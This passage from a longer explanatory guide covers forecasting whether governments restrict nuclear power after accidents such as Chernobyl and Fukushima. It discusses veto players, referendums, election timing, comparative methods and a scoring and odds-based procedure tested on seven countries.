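The Liberal Democratic Party returned to power in December 2012 and wanted to restart reactors quickly. Only six were operating in 2020, according to Koppenborg (2021), in *Nuclear Restart Politics*. Three groups could keep a reactor shut:

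- **The regulator.** Japan created an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012, and no reactor could restart without its approval. Koppenborg, in *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance*, finds that it resisted capture by the industry and that its rules raised the electricity companies' costs.
- **Governors.** Electricity companies by custom seek the consent of the prefecture's governor before a restart. KAPSARC's *The Policymaking Process to Restart Japanese Nuclear Power Plants* describes municipal and prefectural leaders as the most consequential opponents of nuclear power and confirms that local governments can block restarts.
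- **Courts.** Residents can ask a judge to stop a reactor. In March 2016 a district court in Otsu ordered a halt at the Takahama plant, which is in a neighbouring prefecture, although the plant had the regulator's approval. A higher court lifted the order a year later.

The outcome therefore differed from plant to plant. On 31 May 2022 a court in Sapporo ruled against restarting three reactors at Tomari, in northern Japan, because of safety concerns. Two days later the governor of Shimane, in the southwest, approved a restart there, citing national energy policy and the electricity company's importance to the local economy. Both plants had been idle since 2012, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada.

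National policy was much easier to change. *Promotion or Regulation* describes how Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's cabinet changed the policy in February 2023 from using nuclear power as little as possible to using it as much as possible. That decision needed only the cabinet, but it could not by itself restart a reactor.

Veto players caused only part of the delay, since some owners closed old reactors because the upgrades were too expensive. Japan also shows that an accident can create a veto player. A forecaster who listed Japan's veto players in 2010 would have missed the new regulator, which probably did more than any other body to slow the restarts. The regulator may also have made some restarts possible, since KAPSARC considered it credible enough to persuade local politicians to accept nuclear power.

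### Italy's referendums

Tsebelis classes Italy as having many veto players, yet it rejected nuclear power twice. Its voters can bypass the parties in parliament. Under the constitution, 500,000 voters or five regional councils can demand a referendum to repeal all or part of a law. The Constitutional Court decides whether the question is admissible, and the result counts only if more than half of the electorate votes.

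Campaigners collected signatures for the first vote in 1986, and it took place on 8 and 9 November 1987. None of the three nuclear questions asked whether Italy should close its reactors. Voters decided whether to repeal:

- the government's power to choose a site for a plant when local authorities could not agree
- payments to towns that hosted nuclear or coal plants
- the right of the state electricity company, ENEL, to take part in nuclear projects abroad

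About 65% of the electorate voted, and 72% to 81% of the valid votes on each question were for repeal. Legally, the existing reactors could have kept running, but politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 1990. A forecaster who had read only the ballot questions would have expected a much smaller effect.

The second vote concerned laws that Silvio Berlusconi's government had passed to bring nuclear power back. A small opposition party, Italy of Values, collected the signatures for the referendum in 2010, before Fukushima. After the accident, the government suspended its plans and then repealed the main provisions, which might have made the referendum unnecessary. But Italy's highest appeal court applied the question to the new text, and the vote went ahead on 12 and 13 June 2011. Turnout was about 55%, and about 94% voted for repeal.

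That 94% is too high as a measure of opposition. The vote needed a turnout above half to be valid, so supporters of nuclear power had a reason to stay at home, and roughly half of the electorate voted for repeal. Other questions on the same ballot, about water services and ministers' protection from trial, probably raised turnout. Italy has since returned to nuclear planning.

Referendums do not always favour restriction. *Nuclear Power Worldwide* (Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues, 2020) lists votes on nuclear power in Sweden in 1980 and Switzerland in 1990, as well as the first Italian one, and warns that voters may know little about the subject. A forecaster needs to know who can call a referendum, whether it can create a rule or only repeal one, and what turnout it needs. In Italy, anyone could have found out before the accident that a vote was likely in 2011.

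### Emergency powers and legislation

New legislation needs the agreement of every veto player, but one official or agency can use an emergency power alone, because parliament has already passed the law that grants it. Such laws typically let a minister or regulator stop an activity immediately if it seems dangerous.

The United States has many veto players, but the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without a vote in Congress, and could also delay the decision without one. Germany's three-month moratorium in March 2011 also began before parliament had voted.

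Emergency orders are quick to issue but often easy to undo. They usually depend on evidence of danger, so a company can challenge them in court, and the official who issued an order can lift it. A law takes longer to pass but is harder to repeal, because any veto player can block the repeal. Emergency powers are therefore likely to produce moratoriums or temporary closures, and legislation is likely to produce phase-outs.

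Safety powers also tend to make it easier to restrict a technology quickly after an accident than to expand it quickly. A regulator can often stop a reactor in a day, but licensing a new one takes longer.

A government can make lasting rules by decree without a parliamentary vote. France did this after 1958, and Immergut describes how its government also created the social security system by ordinance in 1945, when the parliament was only consultative. Interest groups won concessions once normal parliamentary politics returned, so a rule made this way may not survive intact.

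Leaders can also get results without using formal power. In May 2011, Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked an electricity company to shut the Hamaoka nuclear plant. He had no legal authority to order the shutdown, but the company complied. A request is not a binding restriction, so a forecast question should specify whether a shutdown by request counts or only a binding restriction does.

### Democracy and nuclear power

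Democracies usually give opponents more opportunities to block a project than autocracies do, so we might expect democracies to build less nuclear power. Neumann, Sorge and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Democratic quality and nuclear power*, using 166 countries between 1960 and 2017, and found that less democratic countries were more likely to introduce nuclear power. Countries with nuclear warheads were more likely to continue using nuclear power than not to use it at all.

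Sorge and colleagues found something similar in a separate comparison of 177 countries in 2017. Their estimates imply that moving from the lowest to the highest level of political freedom cuts a country's odds of being a potential newcomer, rather than having no nuclear plans, by about 92%. Among countries that already had reactors, freedom made no statistically clear difference. The newcomer result is weaker than it looks, because a country counted as a potential newcomer if it had signed a single nuclear cooperation agreement, and Sorge and colleagues call most of these countries' plans vague.

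*Failing the formative phase* (Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, 2021), by contrast, found no statistically significant effect of democracy on when countries connected their first sizeable reactor to the grid. It covered 79 countries that had stated an interest in nuclear power and had a large enough grid for it. Fast growth in electricity demand raised the odds of introducing nuclear power more than tenfold, and dependence on imported fuel raised them about threefold.

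Brutschin and colleagues suggest two reasons why Neumann and colleagues found an effect. Eastern European countries were not democracies when they got reactors through the Soviet Union, so an effect of Soviet help could be mistaken for an effect of autocracy. The number of democracies also grew just as suitable new markets ran out. Both objections are plausible, but Brutschin and colleagues do not rule out some effect of democracy. They also cite one study in which democracy sped up construction and another in which autocracy did.

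Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, such as planning a first reactor, connecting one or building more. None of these is a restriction after an accident. *Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann 2012) has the closest evidence. Across 129 countries from 1965 to 2000, major accidents substantially reduced the probability of reactor construction, especially in democracies and in countries with no previous investment in nuclear power. This fits the slowdown in democracies that Makarin and colleagues found after Chernobyl. Accidents may help opponents use veto points against new plants, or voters in democracies may simply have more influence over policy.

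### A procedure

Before an accident, or as soon as possible after one, a forecaster can take three steps:

1. Write down the present rule, and what will happen by the forecast's deadline if nobody acts. Check for licences that expire and for closure dates already in law.
2. List everyone who must agree to change that outcome, including coalition parties, chambers, regional governments, regulators and courts. Note what each wants now, and whether the accident is likely to change it.
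3. Mark anyone who could act alone. Note how long the action could last and who could overturn it.

The results for four countries might look like this:

| Country and date | If nobody acts | Who must agree to change this | Who could act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2011 | Reactors close after 40 years | Coalition parties and parliament | The government, by leaving the law as it is |
| Italy, early March 2011 | Plans for new reactors continue | Coalition parties and both chambers | Voters, through the referendum already requested |
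| Switzerland, early March 2011 | Applications for new reactors continue | Both chambers and, if opponents demand a vote, the public | The Cabinet, by suspending the applications |
| Japan, 2014 | Reactors stay shut | The regulator and the governor, with courts able to intervene | Nobody, for a restart |

Veto players should affect the forecast of a law more than the forecast of an announcement. If a party or chamber that must consent still firmly supports the technology, it seems reasonable to lower the chance of a law bringing closures forward within a year from about 5% to 2%. If everyone who must consent already favours a faster exit, raising that chance to 10% or more seems justified. The 15% to 20% chance of an announced phase-out needs little adjustment in either case.

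The chance of a temporary halt needs a separate estimate. Within a week of the Fukushima accident, at least three of the 29 governments outside Japan with reactors (China, Germany and Switzerland) had suspended approvals or ordered reactors to stop. That suggests a chance of at least about 10%, and more where a minister or regulator has a reason to order a halt and can do so alone.

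## Read the electoral calendar

When a minister can halt a technology alone, an approaching election can provide a reason to do so. Voters pay attention to the technology for a while after an accident, so a government that defends it two weeks before a vote may lose seats. If the vote is two years away, the government can order a review and expect most voters to have lost interest by then.

Attention does not fade at a steady rate, though. Schneider (2025), in *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games*, tracks the share of Germans who considered energy and climate an important issue. That share rose most sharply in 2012, more than a year after Fukushima, when parliament was debating energy laws. *Energy transition by conviction or by surprise?* (2014) reports that energy and climate policy ranked low in the campaign for the September 2013 federal election. German attention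 therefore lasted at least a year and had largely gone after two and a half years, but one country's polls are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Germany from October 2010 to July 2011

Germany is the usual example of an election forcing a government's hand, so the order of events matters:

- **October 2010:** Parliament extended the lives of all 17 reactors.
- **11 March 2011:** The earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima.
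- **14 and 15 March:** Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension for three months and announced the closure of the oldest reactors for the same period.
- **27 March:** Merkel's party, the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), lost power in the state of Baden-Württemberg.
- **Late May:** The government announced that eight reactors would stay shut, six more would close by the end of 2021 and the last three by the end of 2022, as Industrial Info's *Germany Votes to Dump Nuclear Power* (2011) reports. The ethics commission also recommended an exit.
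- **30 June:** The lower house passed the phase-out by 513 votes to 79, with eight abstentions, according to Umweltbundesamt's *Bundestag beschließt Atomausstieg*, a chronicle by the German environment agency.
- **8 July:** The upper house approved it.

The CDU had governed Baden-Württemberg since 1953, according to The Local. It won 39% of the vote, and its ally, the Free Democratic Party (FDP), won 5.3%. The Greens doubled their share to 24.2% and the Social Democrats (SPD) won 23.1%, giving them a combined lead of three percentage points over the CDU and FDP. World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state* puts turnout at 66.2%, about 13 points higher than in 2006. Stützle's *Balance of power* (2011) reports that a few days before the vote, people who had already voted by post asked to change their ballots, which the rules did not allow.

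Merkel blamed Fukushima for the swing to the Greens in Baden-Württemberg, but many voters were also angry about Stuttgart 21, a plan to rebuild Stuttgart's main railway station. In Rhineland-Palatinate, which voted on the same day, the CDU's share rose from 32.8% to 35.2%, while the SPD's fell from 45.6% to 35.7% even though it opposed nuclear power. The Greens made large gains in both states. Voters seem to have moved towards the party most closely identified with opposition to nuclear power, rather than simply away from the party that governed in Berlin.

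### Why Merkel changed course

Fear of losing Baden-Württemberg explains the moratorium well. On the day Merkel announced it, the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, met the Federation of German Industry. According to DW's *Energy vs. Elections* (2011), a newspaper later obtained minutes in which Brüderle attributed the decision to pressure from the coming state elections. Brüderle called the report wrong, the head of the federation said the minutes misrepresented the minister, and a senior CDU politician denied any connection. But Schneider notes that Merkel mentions the elections in her memoirs, along with a 45-kilometre human chain that protesters formed between Stuttgart and a nuclear plant.

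The same fear cannot fully explain the phase-out law. The CDU had already lost the state when parliament voted, and the government could have let the moratorium run out in June. Schneider argues that Merkel wanted to take the Greens' best issue away from them before the next federal election. Seven states voted in 2011, three of them after Baden-Württemberg, so the Greens had further chances to campaign on the issue. In 2013 the CDU and its Bavarian sister party won their best result since 1990, but the euro crisis dominated politics by then, so the result is not evidence that the nuclear decision helped them.

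Merkel may also have wanted to keep a coalition with the Greens possible. The FDP had barely cleared the 5% threshold in Baden-Württemberg and lost all its seats in Rhineland-Palatinate. If the FDP collapsed nationally, as it did in 2013, the CDU would need the SPD or the Greens, and both opposed nuclear power. This motive is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, and in 2013 Merkel formed a government with the SPD. Merkel would also have needed the same policy to court the Greens as to take away their main issue, so we cannot infer her aim from the policy.

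Merkel may instead have changed her mind. She argued that Fukushima had shown that even a country as advanced as Japan could not fully control nuclear risks. Schneider doubts that leading politicians had changed their beliefs, partly because some who pushed for the phase-out, including Markus Söder, then Bavaria's environment minister, now oppose it. But a politician could sincerely have changed position in 2011 and again after the gas crisis of 2022. Schneider also surveyed 48 organisations involved in the policy, but the survey began in August 2011, after the law had passed, so it can't establish what ministers believed in March.

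Lammert, a former CDU member of parliament, has a simpler explanation. He says in Fortune's *Angela Merkel once celebrated as one of the world's most popular politicians* (2024) that Merkel generally did what the majority expected. But the 2010 extension went ahead even though the majority was sceptical.

It seems most likely that the state elections determined how quickly the government acted, and that longer-term competition with the Greens helped make the decision permanent. A change of belief may have contributed too. Forecasters can look up election dates and work out which coalitions are possible, but they can't observe beliefs in advance.

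### Japan's election of December 2012

Japan voted on 16 December 2012, 21 months after the accident. In a newspaper survey cited in AFP's *Japan anti-nuclear vote melts away* (2012), 78% of those who voted wanted to end nuclear power immediately or phase it out. Yet the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the only major party that had not promised to do either, won 294 of the 480 seats, including four of the five district seats in Fukushima prefecture.

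Most voters had priorities other than nuclear power, including the weak economy, insecure jobs and tension with China. Many also wanted to punish the governing Democratic Party, which fell from 230 seats to 57. The party's position on nuclear power was confusing, because it had restarted two reactors that summer but planned to close all reactors in the 2030s. Leonard Schoppa argues in CSIS's *A Vote against the DPJ, Not in Favor of the LDP* that the two largest parties differed only slightly on the issue, so few people would have switched between them because of it.

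The electoral system exaggerated the LDP's support. The party won 27.6% of the proportional vote, barely more than the 26.7% it had won in its heavy defeat in 2009, and turnout fell by ten points. But it took 237 of the 300 single-member districts because its opponents were divided. In one Tokyo district, its candidate won with 29.3%, against 28.9% for the runner-up.

More than 70% of the proportional vote therefore went to other parties, most of which had promised to end nuclear power at some point, so the election looks less like a vote for reactors. However, the parties that campaigned hardest against nuclear power did badly. The Tomorrow Party, for example, fell from 61 seats to nine. These parties were a clear option for voters who cared most about nuclear power, but few people voted for them.

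Politicians seem to have expected this. In a March 2012 survey, 57% of the public opposed restarting reactors and 27% supported it. Among the two leading candidates in each district who answered a similar question before the election, only 26% were opposed and 42% in favour (Gao 2019, *Electoral Candidates' Position-Taking on Nuclear Energy in Post-Fukushima Japan*).

The number of people who would change their vote over an issue matters more for a forecast than the number who hold an opinion on it, and can be far smaller. Even in Japan, attention to the Fukushima disaster may have faded by the December 2012 election, but a divided opposition could have produced the same result much earlier.

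### The Dutch election of May 1986

The Dutch election came 25 days after Chernobyl. Prime Minister Ruud Lubbers's coalition of Christian Democrats and Liberals wanted at least two new nuclear plants and had chosen three possible sites in January 1986. A parliamentary committee met to discuss the sites on 21 April, five days before the accident. The opposition Labour Party brought extra members to the meeting and won a vote to postpone the debate, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Nieuwe kerncentrales, 1986*.

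After the accident, ministers cancelled the new date. On 7 May parliament suspended all decisions on new plants, on a motion from members of the two governing parties (Damveld, 2026, *Plannen kerncentrales van 1972 tot 2026*). Labour went further and promised to cancel the plants.

Polls taken a few days before the election suggested that the coalition could well lose its majority (de Hond, 1986, *The influence of opinion polls*), but it won 81 of the 150 seats. The Christian Democrats gained nine seats, the Liberals lost nine and Labour gained five.

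Reporters explained the election result differently. The Christian Science Monitor's *Landslide win in Dutch vote* concludes that the economy and the welfare state mattered more to voters than nuclear issues. Time credited Lubbers with calming the public by delaying the plants. Both could be right, because the delay gave people less reason to base their vote on nuclear power. The delay may also have been more than a tactic. Lubbers told the American ambassador that Chernobyl had seriously eroded support for nuclear power among the Christian Democrats, according to the CIA's *European Review* (1986).

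The suspension was meant to be temporary, and the government kept the siting procedure open so it could confirm the sites quickly if it later decided to build. A steering group published 20 reports in 1988, but parliament never debated them, and the plants did not go ahead. Whether or not the suspension was an election gesture, it had a lasting effect.

### How far these cases support the theory

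| Vote | Time since the accident | What the national government had done | Result for the governing party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, May 1986 | 25 days | Suspended plans for new plants | Stayed in office |
| Lower Saxony, June 1986 | 7 weeks | Kept its nuclear policy | Stayed in office in the state |
| Baden-Württemberg, March 2011 | 16 days | Suspended the extension and shut the oldest reactors | Lost the state |
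| Japan, December 2012 | 21 months | Planned a phase-out but restarted two reactors | Lost office |

The Lower Saxony election is a serious problem for the theory. The SPD's candidate, Gerhard Schröder, called it a "people's referendum on nuclear power", and a federal election was due the following January. Much as in 2011, the parties were divided, the accident was recent and the vote was close, but the federal government did not abandon nuclear power.

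A government can halt a technology quickly even when no election is near. Italy's government indefinitely postponed two nuclear projects within a month of Chernobyl, although the next national election was more than a year away.

Of the five factors, electoral timing has the weakest evidence. The evidence consists of a few narratives, which people tell partly because timing seemed to matter in them. No large study isolates the effect of timing by comparing governments that faced near and distant elections after the same accident. *The impact of the Fukushima nuclear accident on European energy policy* lists five reasons why Germany and Britain reacted differently: imminent elections, heavier media coverage, growing trust in renewable energy, a history of anti-nuclear protest and a feeling of cultural closeness to Japan. All five made a German restriction more likely, so comparing the two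 countries cannot separate their effects.

A rough check against other countries gives little support to the idea that a nearby election makes restriction more likely. Switzerland and Taiwan held national elections within a year of Fukushima, and both governments announced nuclear phase-outs. But Finland, Canada and Spain also held national elections later in 2011, and none of them adopted a phase-out.

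### What to check

A forecaster can take three steps:

1. List the national and regional elections and referendums due in the next 12 months. Mark any in the next three, and check whether the government could call an early election. A regional vote matters most where the national governing party could lose a state it values.
2. Check whether the issue divides the parties that could win. Compare their manifestos, and look for polls that ask which issues will decide people's votes. A poll that asks only whether people support the technology is much less useful.
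3. Work out which coalition partners the government may need after the next national election, and whether they would insist on a restriction. A current partner polling near the threshold for seats is a warning sign.

An election can also lead to a restriction by replacing the government. France, for example, capped its nuclear capacity three years after the 2012 election brought in a new government. A forecast with a one-year deadline would miss a restriction like this.

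If the government could lose an important vote within three months and the main parties disagree about the technology, it seems reasonable to raise the chance of a temporary halt from about 10% to 25%. The chance of an announced phase-out within a year might rise from 15% or 20% to about 25%. These figures are judgements, and they assume an organised opposition that can use the accident to win votes. A forecaster who has already raised the estimate because of that opposition should add only a few points for the election. If the next vote is more than a year away, or the main parties agree, the electoral calendar is no reason to raise either estimate.

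## Combine the factors and test the forecast on past cases

Often some of the five factors make a restriction more likely while others make it less likely. In March 2011 France had few veto points, which made a restriction easier to pass, but it also had a huge nuclear industry and hardly any organised opposition. Researchers have tried three ways of combining such factors: comparing a few cases in depth, looking for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome, and estimating each factor's separate effect by regression.

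### Comparing a few cases in depth

The fullest recent case comparison is a study by Dei and colleagues of how France, Britain, Germany and Italy responded to the oil crises of the 1970s, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They collected 266 documents, 58 to 75 per country, and sorted their findings under 60 codes. They refined the results in two workshops, with 12 and 18 experts on nuclear systems, and arrived at 21 factors, ranging from grid capacity to public awareness. Political support, media support and public money came up especially often.

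Their main finding is that the combination of these factors before an event shapes the response. The system absorbs the shock where most of the factors favour nuclear power, as in France, but the shock spreads where they are weak or conflict. Because the combination can change, a forecaster needs to score a country afresh for each accident. Germany's nuclear industry, for example, was weaker at the time of Fukushima than at the time of Chernobyl.

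The framework is hard to test because it does not specify how many of the 21 factors must be favourable or which matter most. It also allows a weak system to move towards either expansion or a phase-out after a shock, so it rules out very little.

Dei and colleagues describe themselves as industrial engineers with extensive experience in the nuclear sector. Euratom, the EU's nuclear research programme, funded their work, though they declare no conflict of interest. Their background may have influenced their wording, since they attribute the German and Italian phase-outs largely to public fear and call Italian media coverage biased, but describe the French and British governments' messages as effective communication. Their description of each country's actions is probably more reliable than their explanation of them.

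### Qualitative comparative analysis

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) reduces each factor to yes or no. It lists the combination found in each case, then uses logic to find the simplest statement that covers all cases with a given outcome. A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs with it. The method suits this question because a factor may matter only alongside another.

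Cornelisse (2023), in *Nuclear disasters as critical junctures*, a master's thesis, applied QCA to ten Western European countries. Each country appears twice, once after Fukushima and once after Three Mile Island or Chernobyl, which makes 20 cases. Six of them ended in a major change, meaning a decision to phase out nuclear power or to build no new plants. Counting the thesis's codes gives:

| Condition | Present in the 6 cases of change | Present in the 14 other cases |
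|---|---|---|
| Opponents already had a real place in the policy debate | 6 | 4 |
| Media amplified the risks after the accident | 5 | 4 |
| Election within 60 weeks | 4 | 8 |
| Low share of nuclear electricity | 3 | 7 |
| Low dependence on imported energy | 2 | 7 |

Policy never changed in the ten cases where a single pro-nuclear coalition dominated the debate. Rinscheid (2015), in *Crisis, Policy Discourse, and Major Policy Change*, also treats the kind of debate a country had before the crisis as decisive. A low nuclear share was equally common whether or not policy changed, and elections within the 60-week window were only slightly more common where it did (67% against 57%). However, that window is long, and an election a year away may have little effect.

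The result for the policy debate depends heavily on how Cornelisse classified each country. She knew the outcomes when she did so, and she relied partly on how each country had reacted to the accident. She classified West Germany in 1986 as dominated by one coalition, although the Social Democrats already opposed the Wackersdorf plant before Chernobyl and called for a phase-out within months of the accident. The thesis gives three combinations of conditions that are sufficient for major change. If West Germany were reclassified, two of them would no longer be sufficient, because the country would meet their conditions without having changed its policy.

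The remaining combination, an open debate with no upcoming election, rests on two cases: Switzerland after Chernobyl and Italy after Fukushima. Italy was about to hold a referendum on nuclear power, but Cornelisse did not count it as an election.

Media coverage is also no use to someone forecasting before an accident. Without it, Germany and Spain have identical codes in 2011, and so do Switzerland and Finland. Yet Germany and Switzerland decided to phase out nuclear power, and Spain and Finland did not.

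Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, checked how much the choice of method matters. They ran a QCA on data that Giugni had already analysed by regression, covering ecology, anti-nuclear and peace movements in Italy, Switzerland and the United States. In both analyses, protest appeared to work mainly when public opinion or political allies helped it. In the regression, this explanation fitted the United States best and Italy worst, but in the QCA it fitted Italy best.

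Giugni and Yamasaki think new Italian polling data may explain the difference. They also appear to have made a coding error that affects the Italian result. They score the political allies of Italy's anti-nuclear movement in 1986 at 94.5, below their Italian cut-off of 121, but their analysis of Italy counts those allies as present. Correcting the error would remove allies from the Italian result. They warn that slight changes in measurement can alter QCA results.

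### Regression

Regression estimates the average effect of each factor while holding the others constant, and shows how uncertain each estimate is. It works best with a lot of data. Csereklyei and Fuhrmann could use it because they could record whether each country started building reactors each year, which gives hundreds or thousands of observations.

Restrictions after an accident are much rarer. *Radioactive reversal* (2017), a dissertation, used logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, to study policy change in 49 countries after Fukushima. Its factors included regime type, energy security and public acceptance. The number of factors such a model can reliably include depends less on how many countries it covers than on how many changed course. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten examples of the rarer outcome for each factor, so five factors would need about 50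 restrictions. Even on a generous count, only four governments outside Japan announced, adopted or sped up a phase-out in 2011.

No method can supply reliable weights for the five factors. Case studies help forecasters decide which factors to include, and qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) is a useful reminder to look for combinations of them. A forecaster who uses a simple score with equal weights will at least treat every country the same way.

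### Seven countries on 10 March 2011

Suppose that on the day before the Fukushima accident a forecaster had asked which of seven countries would restrict nuclear power within a year of a major accident. A restriction here means a ban on new building or an announced phase-out, and temporary halts do not count. The forecaster gives each country 0, 1 or 2 points per factor, with more points making a restriction more likely:

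| Factor | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial stake | Has nuclear weapons, or companies that sell whole reactors abroad | Has running reactors but neither of these | Has no running reactors |
| Substitutes | Over half of electricity is nuclear, or over 80% of energy is imported | A replacement exists but is limited, imported or in conflict with climate targets | Nothing to replace, or a domestic replacement is cheap or growing fast |
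| Opposition | No strong national campaign, and neither of the two largest parties wants a restriction | One of these | Both of these |
| Veto points | Two or more parties or chambers outside the main governing party's control must agree to a law | One must agree | None must agree, or a binding referendum is already due |
| Electoral timing | Neither of the votes described in the next two columns | National election within a year, with the parties divided on nuclear power | Important vote within about three months, with the parties divided |

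A total of five or more, half the maximum, counts as a forecast of restriction.

| Country | Stake | Substitutes | Opposition | Veto points | Timing | Total | Forecast | What happened within a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | Restrict | Voters rejected new plants | Hit |
| Germany | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | Restrict | Phase-out law | Hit |
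| Switzerland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Keep | Government announced a phase-out | Miss |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Keep | Kept | Hit |
| Britain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Keep | Kept | Hit |
| United States | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Keep | Kept | Hit |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Keep | No phase-out decision yet | Hit |

Six of the seven forecasts are right. Predicting no restriction in every country would have been right four times, so the score does better, but the test covers very few countries.

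The forecast is wrong about Switzerland. Switzerland's score is lower because several parties share the cabinet and both chambers must agree to a law. But the government could announce its nuclear phase-out in 2011 without a law, and parliament passed one only in 2016. Since the outcome being forecast includes announcements, the score should not have been lowered for the difficulty of passing a law.

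Japan counts as a hit only because the deadline fell before its cabinet decided to phase out nuclear power. Watanabe (2016), in *After the Fukushima Disaster*, dates that decision to September 2012, 18 months after the accident. A two-year deadline would make Japan a second miss, and a bad one, since it has the lowest score. The rules were meant for an accident abroad, and none of the five factors measures the effect of having the accident at home.

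The choice of weights also matters. Veto points have the least certain direction of the five factors, so they are a good one to vary. Doubling their weight gives these totals out of 12:

| Country | Equal weights | Veto points doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 9 | 11 |
| Germany | 8 | 9 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 4 |
| France | 2 | 4 |
| Britain | 2 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 2 |
| Japan | 1 | 2 |

Italy and Germany still rank well ahead of the other countries. France now ties with Switzerland, even though France kept nuclear power and Switzerland decided to give it up, and the United States falls into a tie with Japan for last place. The forecasts for Italy and Germany are therefore fairly robust, but the order of the other countries depends on a weight that nobody knows.

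### Why a good fit proves little

Anyone writing scoring rules for 2011 today already knows what each country did. Lowering the threshold from five points to four would make the forecast correct for Switzerland, and therefore for every country, and it would be easy to invent a reason for the change. The five factors also come from research on these same countries, most of which features Germany prominently.

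A ranking can also look perfect by chance. The three countries that restricted nuclear power within a year have the three highest scores, and a random ranking of seven countries would put those three at the top one time in 35. But a researcher who tries several lists of factors, sets of weights and definitions of the outcome can soon make 35 attempts.

There are also too few countries to test the combinations. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, and five factors scored from 0 to 2 can combine in 243. The 12 democracies that Bernardi and colleagues studied could cover at most 12 of the 32, and Cornelisse's 20 cases cover 15. To get simple results, researchers using QCA software rely on assumed outcomes for combinations that no country has had. Cornelisse checked these assumptions against theory, but no case can confirm them.

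Many studies also choose their cases by outcome. Dei and colleagues picked two countries that kept nuclear power and two that gave it up. *Policy Change or Policy Intractability in Post-Crisis Landscape* (Chien, 2013) compares three places that reversed their policy after Fukushima (Switzerland, Taiwan and Italy) with three that did not (the United States, France and India). This is a reasonable way to look for possible causes, but it makes restriction look as likely as no restriction, although the base rate for a phase-out was about 14%. It also tends to leave out cases such as Spain and Finland, which kept their policies despite resembling the countries that changed theirs.

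Studying only countries that changed policy cannot show whether protest was stronger or weaker where policy stayed the same. *Policy change in nuclear energy* (Yamasaki, 2007) used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to compare 11 cases of major policy change in Western Europe and found that they tended to occur without strong anti-nuclear mobilisation. *A Boolean Analysis of Movement Impact on Nuclear Energy Policy* (2010) goes further and suggests that a highly mobilised movement may make major change less likely. If so, a forecaster should lower the estimated chance of major change when protest grows, but testing this requires a comparison with countries that kept their policy.

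The factors also influence one another. *Abrupt Changes in Nuclear Power Development* (Mattsson, 2014), an undergraduate thesis, explains that building many plants of one design makes each of them cheaper, safer and politically easier to approve, which encourages a country to build more. Protest prolongs licensing, which raises the cost of a plant and makes nuclear power less attractive. A large industry and a weak opposition therefore often result from the same history.

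The scoring table has this fault too. Italy's opposition, veto and timing scores all depend on its referendum. Without the referendum, and with no other campaign or vote in its place, Italy would lose five points and drop to four, below the threshold.

A fairer test would fix the rules and the threshold first, then apply them to countries that weren't used to write them. For Fukushima, those could include Spain, Finland, Belgium and South Korea. The best test would be to publish the scores before the next accident and compare them with what countries do afterward.

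### From a base rate to a forecast

A score ranks countries but does not give a probability. For that, the forecaster can start from the base rate and adjust it using odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

The earlier estimate for a democracy with reactors was a 15% to 20% chance of an announced or accelerated phase-out within a year. The midpoint, 17.5%, gives odds of 0.175 ÷ 0.825, or about 0.21.

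Each piece of evidence then has a likelihood ratio, which is how common it is among countries that restrict divided by how common it is among countries that don't. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To turn the result back into a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

The ratios below are illustrative and come from the judgements already suggested for each factor, not from data. For example, raising the probability from 17.5% to 30% for strong opposition becomes a ratio of about 2.

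| Step | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Industrial stake | × 1 | × 0.5 |
| Substitutes | × 1.6 | × 0.5 |
| Opposition | × 2 | × 0.25 |
| Veto points | × 1 | × 1 |
| Electoral timing | × 1.6 | × 1 |
| Odds using every factor | 1.09 | 0.013 |
| Probability using every factor | 52% | 1% |
| Probability using only the strongest factor | 30% | 5% |

Multiplying all the ratios is correct only if the factors are independent among countries with the same outcome. These factors clearly depend on each other. The German election was dangerous partly because the opposition was strong, and the French opposition was weak partly because the state had built so many reactors. Using only the strongest factor is the opposite mistake, because it ignores what the other factors add. The right forecast is probably between the results of these two methods, perhaps 40% for Germany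 and 3% for France.

Real data could replace some of these ratios, but the data are poor. In Cornelisse's table, an open policy debate appears in all six cases of change and in four of the other 14, a ratio of 3.5. Recoding West Germany in 1986 would lower it to 2.8. The ratio for elections is about 1.2, so the 1.6 used for Germany may be too high. However, a vote 16 days away should matter more than one within 60 weeks.

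The country passed a phase-out law within four months. That one outcome is not enough to judge whether the 40% forecast was too low, because events with that probability happen fairly often.

The same arithmetic helps in judging another person's forecast. To raise Germany's chance from 17.5% to 80%, a forecaster would have needed a combined likelihood ratio of about 19. It would be fair to ask them what evidence, available before the accident, was 19 times as common in countries that restrict a technology as in countries that keep it.

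## Judge whether a restriction will last

Germany took almost twelve years to close its last reactors after passing its 2011 phase-out law. In that time it held three federal elections and went through a gas crisis, and any of these could have ended the phase-out. A forecaster should therefore make two estimates, one of whether a government will adopt a restriction and another of how long it will last:

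P(in force after n years) = P(adopted) × P(lasts n years once adopted)

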